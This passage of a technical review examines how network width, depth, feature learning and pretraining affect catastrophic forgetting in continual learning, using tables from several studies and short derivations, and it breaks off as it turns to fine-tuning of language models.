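| ResNet | 77.1 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 42.0 |
| VGG | 79.7 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 54.3 |

In the ResNet and VGG, the new classifier recovered almost all the lost accuracy. This does not prove that the final features were intact, because the classifier could also use the earlier layers, which had changed less. All three networks also forgot less if the new task's head was trained alone for a few epochs before the whole network was trained. A randomly initialised head probably causes some unnecessary changes to the features at the start of a task.

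### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Lazy networks become linear models as their width grows to infinity, but networks under the maximal update parameterisation do not. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) explains that the kernel of the latter keeps evolving, so linearising around the initial weights can't describe them.

Graldi and colleagues extended dynamical mean field theory to tasks learned in sequence. In an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, all units behave like independent draws from one probability distribution. The kernel is an average over that distribution, and the kernel and the errors together determine how the distribution changes. They could therefore simulate training by sampling 3,000 units, then repeatedly calculating the kernel and taking a small training step.

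The computing time grows with the cube of both the number of examples and the number of tasks. This limited the simulations to 30 MNIST images, three of each digit, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. In one check, a real network of 4,096 units trained for 500 epochs on each of four such tasks. The theory closely matched the network's kernels, its losses on all four tasks and the distribution of its hidden activations, which training had moved far from its initial Gaussian shape.

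With two tasks of 1,000 epochs each, finite networks approached the predicted level of forgetting as they widened. Wider neural tangent networks again forgot less, but wider networks with $\gamma_0=1$ did not. The $\gamma_0$ that gave the lowest final loss was the same in finite and infinite networks. These results show that the pattern on Split CIFAR-10 isn't limited to finite networks. But they concern training loss on 30 images, so they don't show how much a large network forgets when tested on examples it hasn't seen.

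### More similar tasks allow more feature learning

Graldi and colleagues varied the similarity of five Permuted MNIST tasks by shuffling only a central square of each image, as Goldfarb and colleagues had done. They measured similarity as the share of pixels left in place, which overstates how alike the tasks are because the borders of the images are mostly blank.

When tasks were more similar, features changed less at every value of $\gamma_0$. Forgetting began its sharp rise at a higher $\gamma_0$, and the value that gave the best final accuracy moved towards 1. Where successive tasks are identical, training is no longer sequential in any meaningful sense, and full feature learning works best. (The paper's list of contributions states this shift the wrong way round, but its experiments and discussion agree on the direction given here.)

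A similar shift appeared on TinyImageNet. Graldi and colleagues trained networks on five tasks in sequence and varied the number of classes per task between 2, 10 and 40, assuming that tasks with more classes have more in common. With 2 classes per task, an intermediate $\gamma_0$ was best and width did not reduce forgetting. With 40 classes, the best $\gamma_0$ was about 1 and wider networks forgot less, an exception the researchers compare to pretraining.

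In the lazy limit, the theory also reproduces the linear regression result that forgetting is proportional to $\rho^2(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the inner product between matching examples of two tasks with the same labels. Task similarity therefore affects both how much a lazy network forgets and how much feature learning a network can tolerate.

### Does feature learning explain the disagreement?

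Graldi and colleagues suggest that width helped in Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments because short training kept the wider networks fairly lazy, while Wenger and colleagues trained for fifty epochs, which gave the features time to change. This would also explain why Ramasesh and colleagues saw almost no effect after training to perfect training accuracy. The explanation of Mirzadeh and colleagues' result is somewhat uncertain, because they tuned their learning rates instead of lowering them in proportion to width, which the theory of lazy training requires.

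Graldi and colleagues varied how long they trained networks on Split CIFAR-10 under the neural tangent parameterisation. With longer training, features changed more, forgetting rose and the benefit of width shrank. Final accuracy was highest at an intermediate training length, which depended on the width.

The rerun is consistent with their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because longer training also fits each task more closely. The one-example calculation shows that a closer fit increases forgetting even in a lazy network. They say the benefit of width is reduced, whereas Wenger and colleagues could no longer see any benefit. The rerun also leaves out Split CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the original study had found the same pattern.

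A better test would be to train wide and narrow networks for a long time while keeping both lazy. The 30-image experiment comes closest. Width still reduced forgetting in its neural tangent networks after 1,000 epochs per task, which suggests that long training alone needn't remove the benefit. Nobody has shown this in a deep network on photographs.

Some of the results also conflict with the claim that width helps only by reducing feature learning. When Graldi and colleagues fixed $\gamma_0$ below the threshold, wider networks still forgot less, although fixing $\gamma_0$ is supposed to keep feature learning equal across widths. This is possibly because a wider network's kernel varies less between random initialisations. Above the threshold, widening the small networks trained on digits increased forgetting. The measured changes in features show no matching reversal, and Graldi and colleagues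 leave the question open.

The evidence that feature learning increases forgetting is stronger than the evidence about width, and it extends beyond image classifiers. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks of 50 units to place six plants on a circular dial, with a fixed angle between each plant's summer and winter positions. The networks trained for 100 epochs on one angle, then on new plants with the same, a slightly different or a very different angle, and finally on the first task again.

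They controlled feature learning by multiplying the initial weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2, where small weights give rich training. In a closely related experiment, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning* (2026) found that performance on returning to the first task dropped most when the second angle was very different and the initial weights were smallest. Korte and colleagues caution that changing the initial weights also affects how easily a network trains, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate feature learning.

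Theory for realistic feature-learning networks remains limited. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* covers only lazy networks and calls the existing results on feature learning preliminary. The deep-network experiments of Graldi and colleagues mostly use five tasks of small images, with five or ten epochs per task. A best $\gamma_0$ near 0.1 has therefore been shown only for those benchmarks, and their results with more similar tasks show that the best value can change.

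## Is it width or the number of parameters that matters?

The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how much a network forgets. In experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues, wide, shallow networks forgot less than deep, narrow ones of about the same size, and adding layers often increased forgetting. A newer comparison found a much smaller difference between wide and deep networks. It is unclear whether depth itself causes forgetting, because the usual ways of setting up a network make deeper ones train differently.

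### Networks of similar size

Mirzadeh and colleagues grouped networks with roughly equal numbers of parameters and trained them for five epochs per task, as in their width experiments. The table gives means and standard deviations. The first four rows show fully connected networks on Rotated MNIST, with depth counted in hidden layers, and the rest show WideResNets on Split CIFAR-100.

| Depth | Width | Parameters | Average forgetting (points) | Average accuracy (%) |
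|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 217,000 | 35.4 ± 1.3 | 68.9 ± 1.1 |
| 2 | 256 | 269,000 | 31.4 ± 0.5 | 71.1 ± 0.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 664,000 | 32.1 ± 0.8 | 70.4 ± 0.6 |
| 2 | 512 | 670,000 | 29.6 ± 0.4 | 72.6 ± 0.3 |
| 28 | ×2 | 1.61 million | 37.1 ± 2.5 | 46.6 ± 2.6 |
| 10 | ×4 | 1.69 million | 33.8 ± 2.2 | 53.8 ± 2.7 |
| 28 | ×3 | 3.58 million | 36.2 ± 2.0 | 49.4 ± 1.8 |
| 16 | ×4 | 3.24 million | 37.0 ± 2.8 | 50.1 ± 2.6 |
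| 10 | ×8 | 3.72 million | 29.4 ± 2.5 | 59.7 ± 2.3 |

The shallowest network forgot least in every group. The first pair is only loosely matched because the wider network has 24% more parameters, but the gap remains in the second pair, where the parameter counts differ by only 1%. On the photographs, the 3.3-point gap between the two smallest networks is not much larger than the variation between runs. The gap of about 7 points among the larger networks is more convincing.

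Extra layers did not reduce forgetting, even when they added many parameters. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units has about 118,000 parameters and forgot 31.5 points. Adding six more layers of the same width nearly doubled the number of parameters and raised forgetting to 35.4 points. At a width of 256, the same change raised forgetting by only 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs. Depth may therefore increase forgetting less in wider networks.

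Differences in learning don't explain these results. Judging by their average accuracy and forgetting, all four digit networks learned each task to about 96% or 97% accuracy. On the photographs, the 28-layer network with 3.58 million parameters had a learning accuracy of at most 84%, compared with 87.5% for the 10-layer network of similar size, so it forgot more despite learning less. Longer training might change the photograph results, since Wenger and colleagues found that width no longer reduced forgetting after fifty epochs per task.

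Lu, Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison with larger networks in *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025). They split 100 ImageNet classes into ten tasks with a shared head and trained variants of ResNet-18 with iCaRL, which replays stored images (2,000 in this case).

| Depth | Initial channels | Parameters | Accuracy on new tasks (%) | Average forgetting (points) | Forgetting rate (%) |
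|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 11.10 million | 83.4 ± 0.8 | 33.2 ± 1.3 | 39.2 ± 2.1 |
| 18 | 64 | 11.23 million | 86.4 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 1.6 | 41.1 ± 2.1 |
| 26 | 52 | 11.56 million | 86.7 ± 0.7 | 36.0 ± 1.8 | 41.2 ± 2.4 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that width helps a network keep old tasks and depth helps it learn new ones. The evidence for depth is stronger. The widest network scored 3 points lower than ResNet-18 on learning new tasks, while its forgetting rate was only 1.9 points lower, less than one standard deviation. Assuming each task's accuracy peaked right after training on it, all three networks finished with an average accuracy of about 54%, so trading depth for width made almost no difference to the final result.

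Other work also suggests that size is not decisive. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Neural Networks for Continual Learning*, redesigned two standard image networks and got better results with 61% to 97% fewer parameters. *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* (2026), a paper on navigating by smell, reports that deeper networks with many connections removed beat wider, shallower ones in nearly every experiment. It attributes this to small training sets and predicts that width would help more with plenty of data.

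### Which layer is wide

Where the extra width goes also matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues varied the three hidden layers of a network separately on Rotated MNIST.

| Units in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Parameters | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 64, 64 | 59,200 | 37.2 ± 0.6 |
| 64, 64, 1,024 | 131,200 | 37.2 ± 0.8 |
| 64, 1,024, 64 | 183,100 | 36.9 ± 0.7 |
| 256, 256, 64 | 283,800 | 32.8 ± 0.8 |
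| 256, 256, 1,024 | 540,200 | 33.6 ± 0.8 |
| 1,024, 64, 64 | 874,200 | 29.8 ± 1.1 |
| 1,024, 1,024, 1,024 | 2.91 million | 27.8 ± 0.5 |

Widening only the second layer tripled the number of parameters without reducing forgetting. Widening only the first layer reduced forgetting by 7.4 points, which was most of the improvement from widening all three layers. The first layer also gains the most parameters per added unit, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of width from the effect of parameter count. But the network with 540,200 parameters forgot at least as much as the one with 283,800, so adding parameters without widening the first layer didn't reduce forgetting in that case.

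The first layer may not matter most in other networks. In the convolutional networks described earlier, a wider final layer reduced forgetting considerably. Lu and colleagues found a much smaller effect in ResNet-18. Giving its classifier four times as many inputs lowered forgetting from 35.8 to 34.2 points, but it also lowered accuracy on new tasks.

### The same functions but different forgetting

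Mirzadeh and colleagues compare a linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, with a two-layer network that has no nonlinearity, $f(x)=v\cdot(Ux)$, where $U$ contains the weights into the $h$ hidden units and $v$ contains the weights out of them. The two models represent the same functions.

Suppose every input of task 1 is perpendicular to every input of task 2, so that the linear model forgets nothing. In the two-layer network, a gradient step on an example $x_2$ whose output is too low by $e$ makes the changes

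$$\Delta U=\eta\,e\,v\,x_2^\top,\qquad \Delta v=\eta\,e\,Ux_2.$$

The first change has no effect on the output for an old input $x_1$, because $x_2^\top x_1=0$. The second changes that output by $\eta\,e\,(Ux_2)\cdot(Ux_1)$, which is usually not zero because perpendicular inputs need not have perpendicular hidden representations.

For example, suppose a network with two inputs and one hidden unit has all three weights equal to 1 after task 1. Its output on the old input (1, 0) is 1, as task 1 required. Task 2 requires an output of 4 on (0, 1). With very small steps, gradient descent raises the output weight and the second input weight together until both equal 2. This doubles the output on the old input to 2. A linear model with weights (1, 1) would move to (1, 4) and forget nothing.

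Mirzadeh and colleagues prove that such a network must forget when its hidden layer has no more units than task 1 has examples, provided that $v$ changes and the task 1 examples activate the hidden units in enough independent ways. Widening the hidden layer can reduce forgetting. If $U$ stays close to its random starting values, the cosine between $Ux_1$ and $Ux_2$ is typically about $1/\sqrt h$, so a very wide network forgets almost nothing here. Forgetting therefore depends on width even though the network can compute the same functions at every width. Parameter count doesn't predict forgetting either, since the linear model has the fewest parameters and forgets the least.

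Repeating the tasks doesn't always prevent forgetting. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) study classification with a very weak penalty on moving the weights. Training on a task then amounts to moving to the nearest weights that classify all its examples with a fixed margin. For linear models, the set of such weights is convex, and repeated training on the tasks leads to weights that solve all of them. For models with several layers, the set may not be convex, and the paper shows that a model with four parameters can forget catastrophically with just two tasks. It also proves that deep networks converge if they start close enough to a shared solution, although greater depth tends to slow convergence.

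### Do gradients grow with depth?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that deeper networks forget more because their early layers receive larger gradients, which push the weights further from the old solution. During training, the gradient passes backwards through the layers, and each layer's weights can stretch or shrink it. If $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$, $K$ is the last layer, and $\Lambda_i$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch a vector, then in a network of ReLUs

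$$\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_l}\right\|\le\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_K}\right\|\prod_{i=l+1}^{K}\Lambda_i.$$

They found that $\Lambda_i$ was above 1 in every layer of their digit networks, so the bound grows exponentially with depth. But an upper bound can't prove that the gradient grows. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has $\Lambda_i=2$, so across eight such layers the bound allows the gradient to grow 256-fold. Without any nonlinearity, though, the layers cancel in pairs and the gradient's length doesn't change. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is unusable when $\Lambda_i$ exceeds 1 and offer it only as a possible explanation.

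The paper's direct measurements of the gradient are better evidence. During training on the fifth rotation, the gradient at the first layer was almost three times as large in a network with eight hidden layers as in one with two. Widening the network either barely changed this gradient or made it smaller.

It is still uncertain whether the larger gradients cause the extra forgetting. A smaller learning rate can offset a larger gradient, and the learning rates differed between networks. The derivation also leaves out the normalisation layers and shortcut connections in WideResNets, so it doesn't directly explain the results on photographs. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) briefly suggests another mechanism. In a deep network, each feature depends on the layers before it, so changing a feature requires coordinated changes in several layers.

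### Deep networks that stop learning

Guha and Lakshman also expected depth to increase forgetting, because their bound on output changes contains the factor $L2^L$, which more than doubles with each added layer. Their experiments only partly agree. Between one and three hidden layers, forgetting rose on rotated clothing and traffic signs but showed no clear trend on digits or house numbers. These are the results for two of the datasets at a width of 16,384:

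| Dataset | Hidden layers | Average forgetting (points) | Learning accuracy (%) | Forgetting ÷ learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1 | 25.6 | 74.4 | 34% |
| | 2 | 30.1 | 74.4 | 40% |
| | 3 | 35.6 | 73.5 | 48% |
| House numbers | 1 | 44.8 | 73.5 | 61% |
| | 2 | 46.2 | 80.0 | 58% |
| | 3 | 44.0 | 79.7 | 55% |

The traffic-sign networks learned about equally well at all three depths, so greater depth seems to have made them forget more. On the house numbers, the deeper networks lost a slightly smaller share of what they had learned.

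Beyond four hidden layers, forgetting fell again on every dataset except the digits. Guha and Lakshman attribute this to vanishing gradients, which became so small on their way back through the network that the early layers learned little. Accuracy dropped, so there was less to forget. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the opposite, gradients that grew with depth, even though both groups used plain ReLU networks. Whether gradients grow or shrink with depth evidently depends on how the network is set up and trained.

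### Depth and feature learning

Graldi and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that depth increases feature learning under both of the parameterisations they used to study width. They tested this on Split CIFAR-10 with residual networks, in which each block adds something to the output of the previous one:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+\beta\,W_\ell\,\varphi(h_\ell).$$

Normally $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ for a network of width $N$, however many blocks there are. In networks 64 units wide, adding blocks first raised the forgetting rate. With still more blocks, the networks stopped learning and did no better than guessing.

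A depth-corrected version of the maximal update parameterisation uses $\beta=1/\sqrt{LN}$ for a network with $L$ blocks. Each block contributes less as the network gets deeper, which keeps the amount of feature learning about the same. With this correction, the forgetting rate and the error on newly learned tasks stayed roughly constant as depth increased. The best feature-learning parameter $\gamma_0$ also stayed near 0.1 at every depth, whereas it varied with depth under the uncorrected rule.

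Graldi and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It suggests that depth doesn't have to increase forgetting, but it doesn't show that feature learning is the reason. The correction also limits how much activations and gradients can grow with depth, so the gradient-growth explanation could also account for the result. Depth didn't improve learning on these tasks either, perhaps because CIFAR-10 is simple enough for a shallow network.

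In networks whose features hardly change, depth may even be helpful. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, analysed infinitely wide networks with a shared head that make the smallest weight change needed to fit each new task. In a simplified version of their theory, the loss on task 1's training examples after task 2, relative to a network that always outputs zero, is

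$$F=2(\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}-\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}).$$

The quantity $\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}$ measures how much the tasks rely on the same features, and $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}$ measures how similarly they use them. When two tasks have identical inputs, $\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}$ is 1 and $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}$ is the correlation $\rho$ between their labels. These values give the $2(1-\rho)$ of Karakida and Akaho.

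Shan and colleagues calculated forgetting for networks with one to nine hidden layers on permuted and split versions of several image datasets. After two tasks, forgetting fell steadily with depth in every case, because the tasks conflicted less in the features of deeper networks. The benefit of depth was less clear over long sequences of tasks with mildly permuted images. Deeper networks took more tasks to reach their final level of forgetting, but that level changed little with depth and may have been lowest at an intermediate depth.

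These results don't contradict the experiments in which depth was harmful, because the theory describes networks that train lazily at any depth. The results also concern training examples, so they don't show that adding layers to an ordinary network would improve its test accuracy on old tasks.

### Using a tenth of the units for each task

Forgetting can also change greatly when depth and width stay the same. Guha and Lakshman trained networks with one hidden layer in which each task used only a random 10% of the hidden units, leaving the rest inactive and unchanged.

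| Dataset, width 16,384 | Units used per task | Average forgetting (points) | Learning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | All | 27.9 | 94.9 |
| | 10% | 0.2 | 97.9 |
| Rotated Fashion MNIST | All | 44.3 | 84.5 |
| | 10% | 8.5 | 86.8 |

Forgetting almost disappeared on the digits and fell by about four fifths on the clothing, and the networks learned new tasks slightly better than before.

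This method protects old tasks by separating them in advance. Each task uses about 1,640 units and shares only about 164 of them with any other task. Training on four later tasks retrains about a third of the first task's units and leaves the rest unchanged. With five tasks, giving each one its own fifth of the units would remove the overlap, much like training five separate networks.

The sparse networks also gave each task its own output classes, while the ordinary networks shared the same classes across tasks, so some of the improvement probably comes from this change. Guha and Lakshman say the result agrees with their theory. But if nothing else in their bound changes, using 10% of the units should lower it by only about 35% on the digits, far less than the 99% fall in forgetting.

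The network also needs a task label for each image at test time, so that it can activate the right units and read the right outputs. An ordinary network with a shared head can classify a rotated digit without being given its angle.

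## Does pretraining decide whether larger models forget less?

Pretraining makes the benefit of size much more dependable, but it probably isn't necessary. When image models first train on a large general dataset, the larger ones forget less across a wide range of later tasks. The main evidence that size doesn't help without pretraining comes from networks that were made deeper rather than wider and trained for about 300 epochs per task. Other studies had already found that size helps little when networks are made deeper or trained that long.

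### The forgetting frontier

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained three vision transformers and five ResNets on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. They trained each model first on five classes of CIFAR-10 (task A) and then on the other five (task B), using a separate head and 500 updates for each task.

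A model can keep its old skills by learning little that is new, so a single measure of forgetting may mislead. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore repeated the training on task B at several learning rates and recorded accuracy on both tasks during each run. The forgetting frontier gives the highest accuracy on task B that the model reached while keeping at least a given accuracy on task A. Suppose a model passes through accuracies on A and B of (95, 80), (93, 90), (92, 88) and (85, 94). The third result is worse than the second on both tasks, so the frontier consists of the other three. A model whose frontier lies above another's everywhere is better, however much weight we give to each task.

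Larger models had better frontiers in both families. While learning task B, the smallest transformer (5.7 million parameters) lost about 6.5% on task A, and the largest (86.7 million) lost less than half a percent. The largest model lost less even though it started slightly higher on task A, at 99.4% compared with 95.3%. For comparison, the paper cites a ResNet-18 from earlier work that lost close to 40% without protection against forgetting, 20% with EWC and 5% with a replay buffer.

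The trend also held in longer sequences and with a shared head. On ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, the largest transformer lost 1.8% per task on average and 2.9% at most. In the shared-head version, the broad categories stayed the same but the classes within them changed, for example from dolphins to whales.

Ramasesh and colleagues also split six other image collections into two tasks each and fitted power laws, in which error is proportional to a power of the number of parameters.

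| Dataset | Exponent, transformers | Exponent, ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | −0.70 | −0.89 |
| Flowers | −0.99 | −1.53 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | −0.31 | −1.06 |
| Birds | −0.40 | −0.62 |
| Clip art | −0.38 | −0.62 |
| Cars | −0.40 | −0.47 |

An exponent of −0.31 means that doubling the parameters cuts the error by about 19%, and −1.53 means a cut of about 65%. The error is the best average over both tasks, so it also falls when a larger model learns each task better, and these figures are therefore not rates of forgetting. The transformer fits use only three model sizes.

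The house numbers are a useful test because they look unlike the pretraining photographs. A new classifier trained on the frozen features of a pretrained ResNet-101 reached only 38% accuracy on them, against 90% when the whole network was trained. Larger size still helped on this task, so the benefit isn't limited to tasks where the pretrained features are already enough.

### Deeper as well as wider

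The largest transformer is three times as wide as the smallest (768 units against 256) and three times as deep (12 layers against 4), so the experiment can't separate the effects of width and depth. But the ResNets grew from 26 to 200 layers at a fixed width, so their whole improvement came with depth.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found the opposite in networks trained from scratch, where extra layers often increased forgetting. Pretraining may therefore change the effect of depth more than the effect of width. Testing this would require pretrained models that differ only in width, which the study didn't include.

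### Matching the first-task accuracy

Larger pretrained models learn task A better, which might itself explain why they forget less. To check this, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training each pretrained ResNet on task A once it matched the accuracy of the same network trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot far less, and the larger ones forgot least. The networks trained from scratch had roughly the same frontier at every size. Ramasesh and colleagues concluded that a network needs pretraining to benefit from scale.

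The first half of this result is convincing. The short training on task A probably wasn't what protected the handicapped networks, because pretrained models in a separate test had much the same frontier after anywhere from 100 to 5,000 updates on task A.

The conclusion about scale is weaker because the networks trained from scratch differed only in depth, so the comparison doesn't directly test width. They also received 15,000 updates per task, or about 300 epochs at the stated batch size, and Wenger and colleagues could no longer see a benefit from width after 50 epochs. The result is consistent with the 2020 null result on width, which also followed long training, but it leaves open whether wider networks forget less when trained from scratch for only a few epochs.

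Pretraining also helps when size stays the same. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (Mehta, Patil and colleagues, 2021) compared a pretrained ResNet-18 with a randomly initialised one. The pretraining data excluded 267 classes that resembled those in CIFAR-100. On a sequence of five quite different image datasets, the pretrained network forgot 38.3 points and the other 51.5, even though the pretrained one had learned each task better. On five similar tasks from CIFAR-100, the pretrained network forgot only about 7 points. Pretraining seems to protect much less when the later tasks have little in common.

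The pretraining dataset doesn't need to be enormous. In the 2022 experiments, a transformer pretrained on one sixteenth of ImageNet-21k lost only about 3% on the CIFAR-10 sequence. Longer pretraining improved the frontier in every model tested, and pretraining without labels also worked.

### Less overlap between classes

Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models forget less because they represent different classes more separately. Let the rows of $f_A$ be a network's last hidden activations on images of class $A$, and define $f_B$ in the same way. With $\Theta_{AB}=f_Af_B^\top$, the overlap between the classes is

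$$S_{AB}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{AB}\Theta_{AB}^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{AA}\Theta_{AA}^\top)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{BB}\Theta_{BB}^\top)}}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between the activation vectors of every image in one class and every image in the other. The overlap is 0 if all these pairs of vectors are perpendicular. With one image per class, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

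After training on task A, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a ResNet-101 trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one. In the one-image case, those values correspond to angles of about 18° and 47°. Like forgetting, overlap fell with size in both families of pretrained models but showed no clear trend in the ResNets trained from scratch.

The frozen-feature model from the 2020 paper by Ramasesh and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, because smaller inner products between old and new features limit how much the network can forget. But it also implies that forgetting can peak at intermediate overlap. In the earlier example with one input per task, widening the angle from 18° to 47° lowers the error on task 1 from about 3.5 to 1.3 if the labels are opposite, but raises it from 0.002 to 0.047 if they match. Lower overlap therefore helps mainly when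 the tasks conflict. The model also fits the main CIFAR-10 experiment only loosely, since a network with separate heads and frozen features would forget nothing. Ramasesh and colleagues say the measurements suggest a partial explanation, which seems about right.

Mehta and colleagues propose that pretrained networks settle in flatter regions of the loss. If training on task 2 moves the weights by $\Delta w$ from a minimum $w_1$ of task 1's loss, then approximately

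$$\mathcal L_1(w_2)-\mathcal L_1(w_1)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top\nabla^2\mathcal L_1(w_1)\,\Delta w\le\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta w\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the loss's greatest curvature at $w_1$. On the five image datasets, pretrained and randomly initialised networks moved about equally far, but task 1's loss rose much more in the latter. A measure of how steeply the loss can rise near the final weights was 0.2 with pretraining and 5.7 without. Training that deliberately seeks flat regions also reduced forgetting, so flatness is probably more than a by-product. Since the image experiments used only one size of network, they don't show whether larger models find flatter regions.

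### Forgetting the pretraining data

The models that barely forgot task A could still forget much of what they had learned from ImageNet-21k. Ramasesh and colleagues measured accuracy on that dataset before and after training on CIFAR-10 or the house numbers.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy after pretraining (%) | After CIFAR-10 (%) | After house numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transformer | 5.7 million | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
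| Middle transformer | 19.6 million | 37.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| Largest transformer | 86.7 million | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-26 | 14.0 million | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-200 | 62.6 million | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

Larger models kept a larger share of their accuracy, but ResNets of every size lost nearly all of theirs after training on house numbers. ResNet-200 lost more accuracy points than ResNet-26 (44.3 against 37.9) because it started with higher accuracy. Telling thousands of categories apart may leave less room for error than telling five apart. The half-percent figure measures forgetting between two small, related tasks, not how well a large model preserves its general knowledge.

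### A broad first task

Networks trained from scratch can show a similar effect if their first task is broad enough. Graldi and colleagues use this to explain why width helped on their TinyImageNet tasks with 40 classes but not on those with 2. They compared how much the features changed during the first task and during later ones.

With 2 classes per task, a higher feature-learning parameter $\gamma_0$ produced more change during both the first task and the later ones. With 40 classes, it produced more change during the first task, but beyond a certain $\gamma_0$ the later tasks brought no further feature learning, and raising $\gamma_0$ reduced forgetting. Graldi and colleagues suggest that the first task had already produced features the later tasks could reuse, so the network trained almost lazily from then on. They call this the pretraining effect.

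This explanation would connect the results on pretraining with those on lazy training, since wider networks forget less when their features don't change much. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first task, because all five tasks had 40 classes and each had 20 times as many images as a two-class task. A better test would follow one broad task with several narrow ones. The explanation also fits the 2022 study's house-number results less easily, because the pretrained features had to change considerably there and larger models still forgot less.

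### Robot-control models trained from scratch

Models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements provide more direct evidence that size can help without pretraining. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) mainly examines large pretrained models, but includes a small experiment with one model, Pi0, trained from scratch at five sizes. The models learned by imitating demonstrations of simulated tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate, and replayed stored examples of earlier tasks. Forgetting here is the drop in a task's success rate after it is first learned, averaged over all later stages of the sequence.

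| Language and action parameters | Vision parameters | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.5 million | 11.0 |
| 17 million | 80 million | 6.3 |
| 17 million | 400 million | 2.6 |
| 250 million | 80 million | −4.8 |
| 250 million | 400 million | −5.2 |

Forgetting fell whenever either part of the model grew, and the two models with 250 million language and action parameters improved on old tasks while learning new ones. The model with 330 million parameters in total did better than the one with 417 million, apparently because more of its parameters were in the language and action parts.

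The study describes this as an initial investigation, and the table gives neither success rates nor variation between runs. Success rates matter because a model that has only half learned a task has little performance to lose and can improve during replay. Across three sets of tasks, the full-size Pi0 trained from scratch succeeded on 65.5% of attempts at newly learned tasks, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained version, yet both showed slightly negative forgetting.

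Poor learning probably isn't the whole explanation. A much smaller model with about 15 million parameters, also without robot pretraining, reached a similar success rate of 67.8% but forgot 19.1 points. Its design and training schedule were different, so this comparison doesn't isolate size either. Together with the width experiments on digits and photographs, these results suggest that size can sometimes help without pretraining. But the robot results may depend on replay. Without it, even the pretrained Pi0 forgot 70 points on one set of tasks and 56 on another.

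Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, made the converse comparison, between a large and a small robot model that were both pretrained. The models learned by trial and error instead of imitation, without replay. The large model had 7 billion parameters and forgot 0.3 points. Its training changed only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). The small model had 12 million parameters and forgot 11.4 points. That figure understates the damage, because the small model's average success on the tasks fell from about 67% before the sequence to 13% at the end.

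Size and pretraining alone were not enough to prevent forgetting. The large model forgot 78.7 points when it learned from demonstrations, and 40.9 points when it learned by trial and error but with all its weights being updated.

Hu and colleagues attribute the advantage of large models partly to the fact that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. As in the width experiments, this can't explain much of the gap, because random directions are already nearly perpendicular in the small model. They also estimated how sharply the pretraining loss curves along the new task's gradient, and got 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. This measurement is more relevant, but they divided each model's curvatures by its own largest value, so a single extreme weight could make the large model look less prone to forgetting than it is.

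## Do larger language models forget less when they are fine-tuned?

Larger language models often lose a smaller share of their abilities when they are fine-tuned, but the pattern isn't reliable, and comparisons by size are easy to get wrong. One study found that larger models forgot more, and another found no consistent trend across seven models. The amount of pretraining text per parameter may predict forgetting better than parameter count, though most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

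### Billions of parameters, trillions of tokens

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. This pretraining serves as the first task. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as answers to instructions or code in an unfamiliar programming language. Researchers measure forgetting as a drop in scores on general tests or as a rise in the model's loss on text like its pretraining data.

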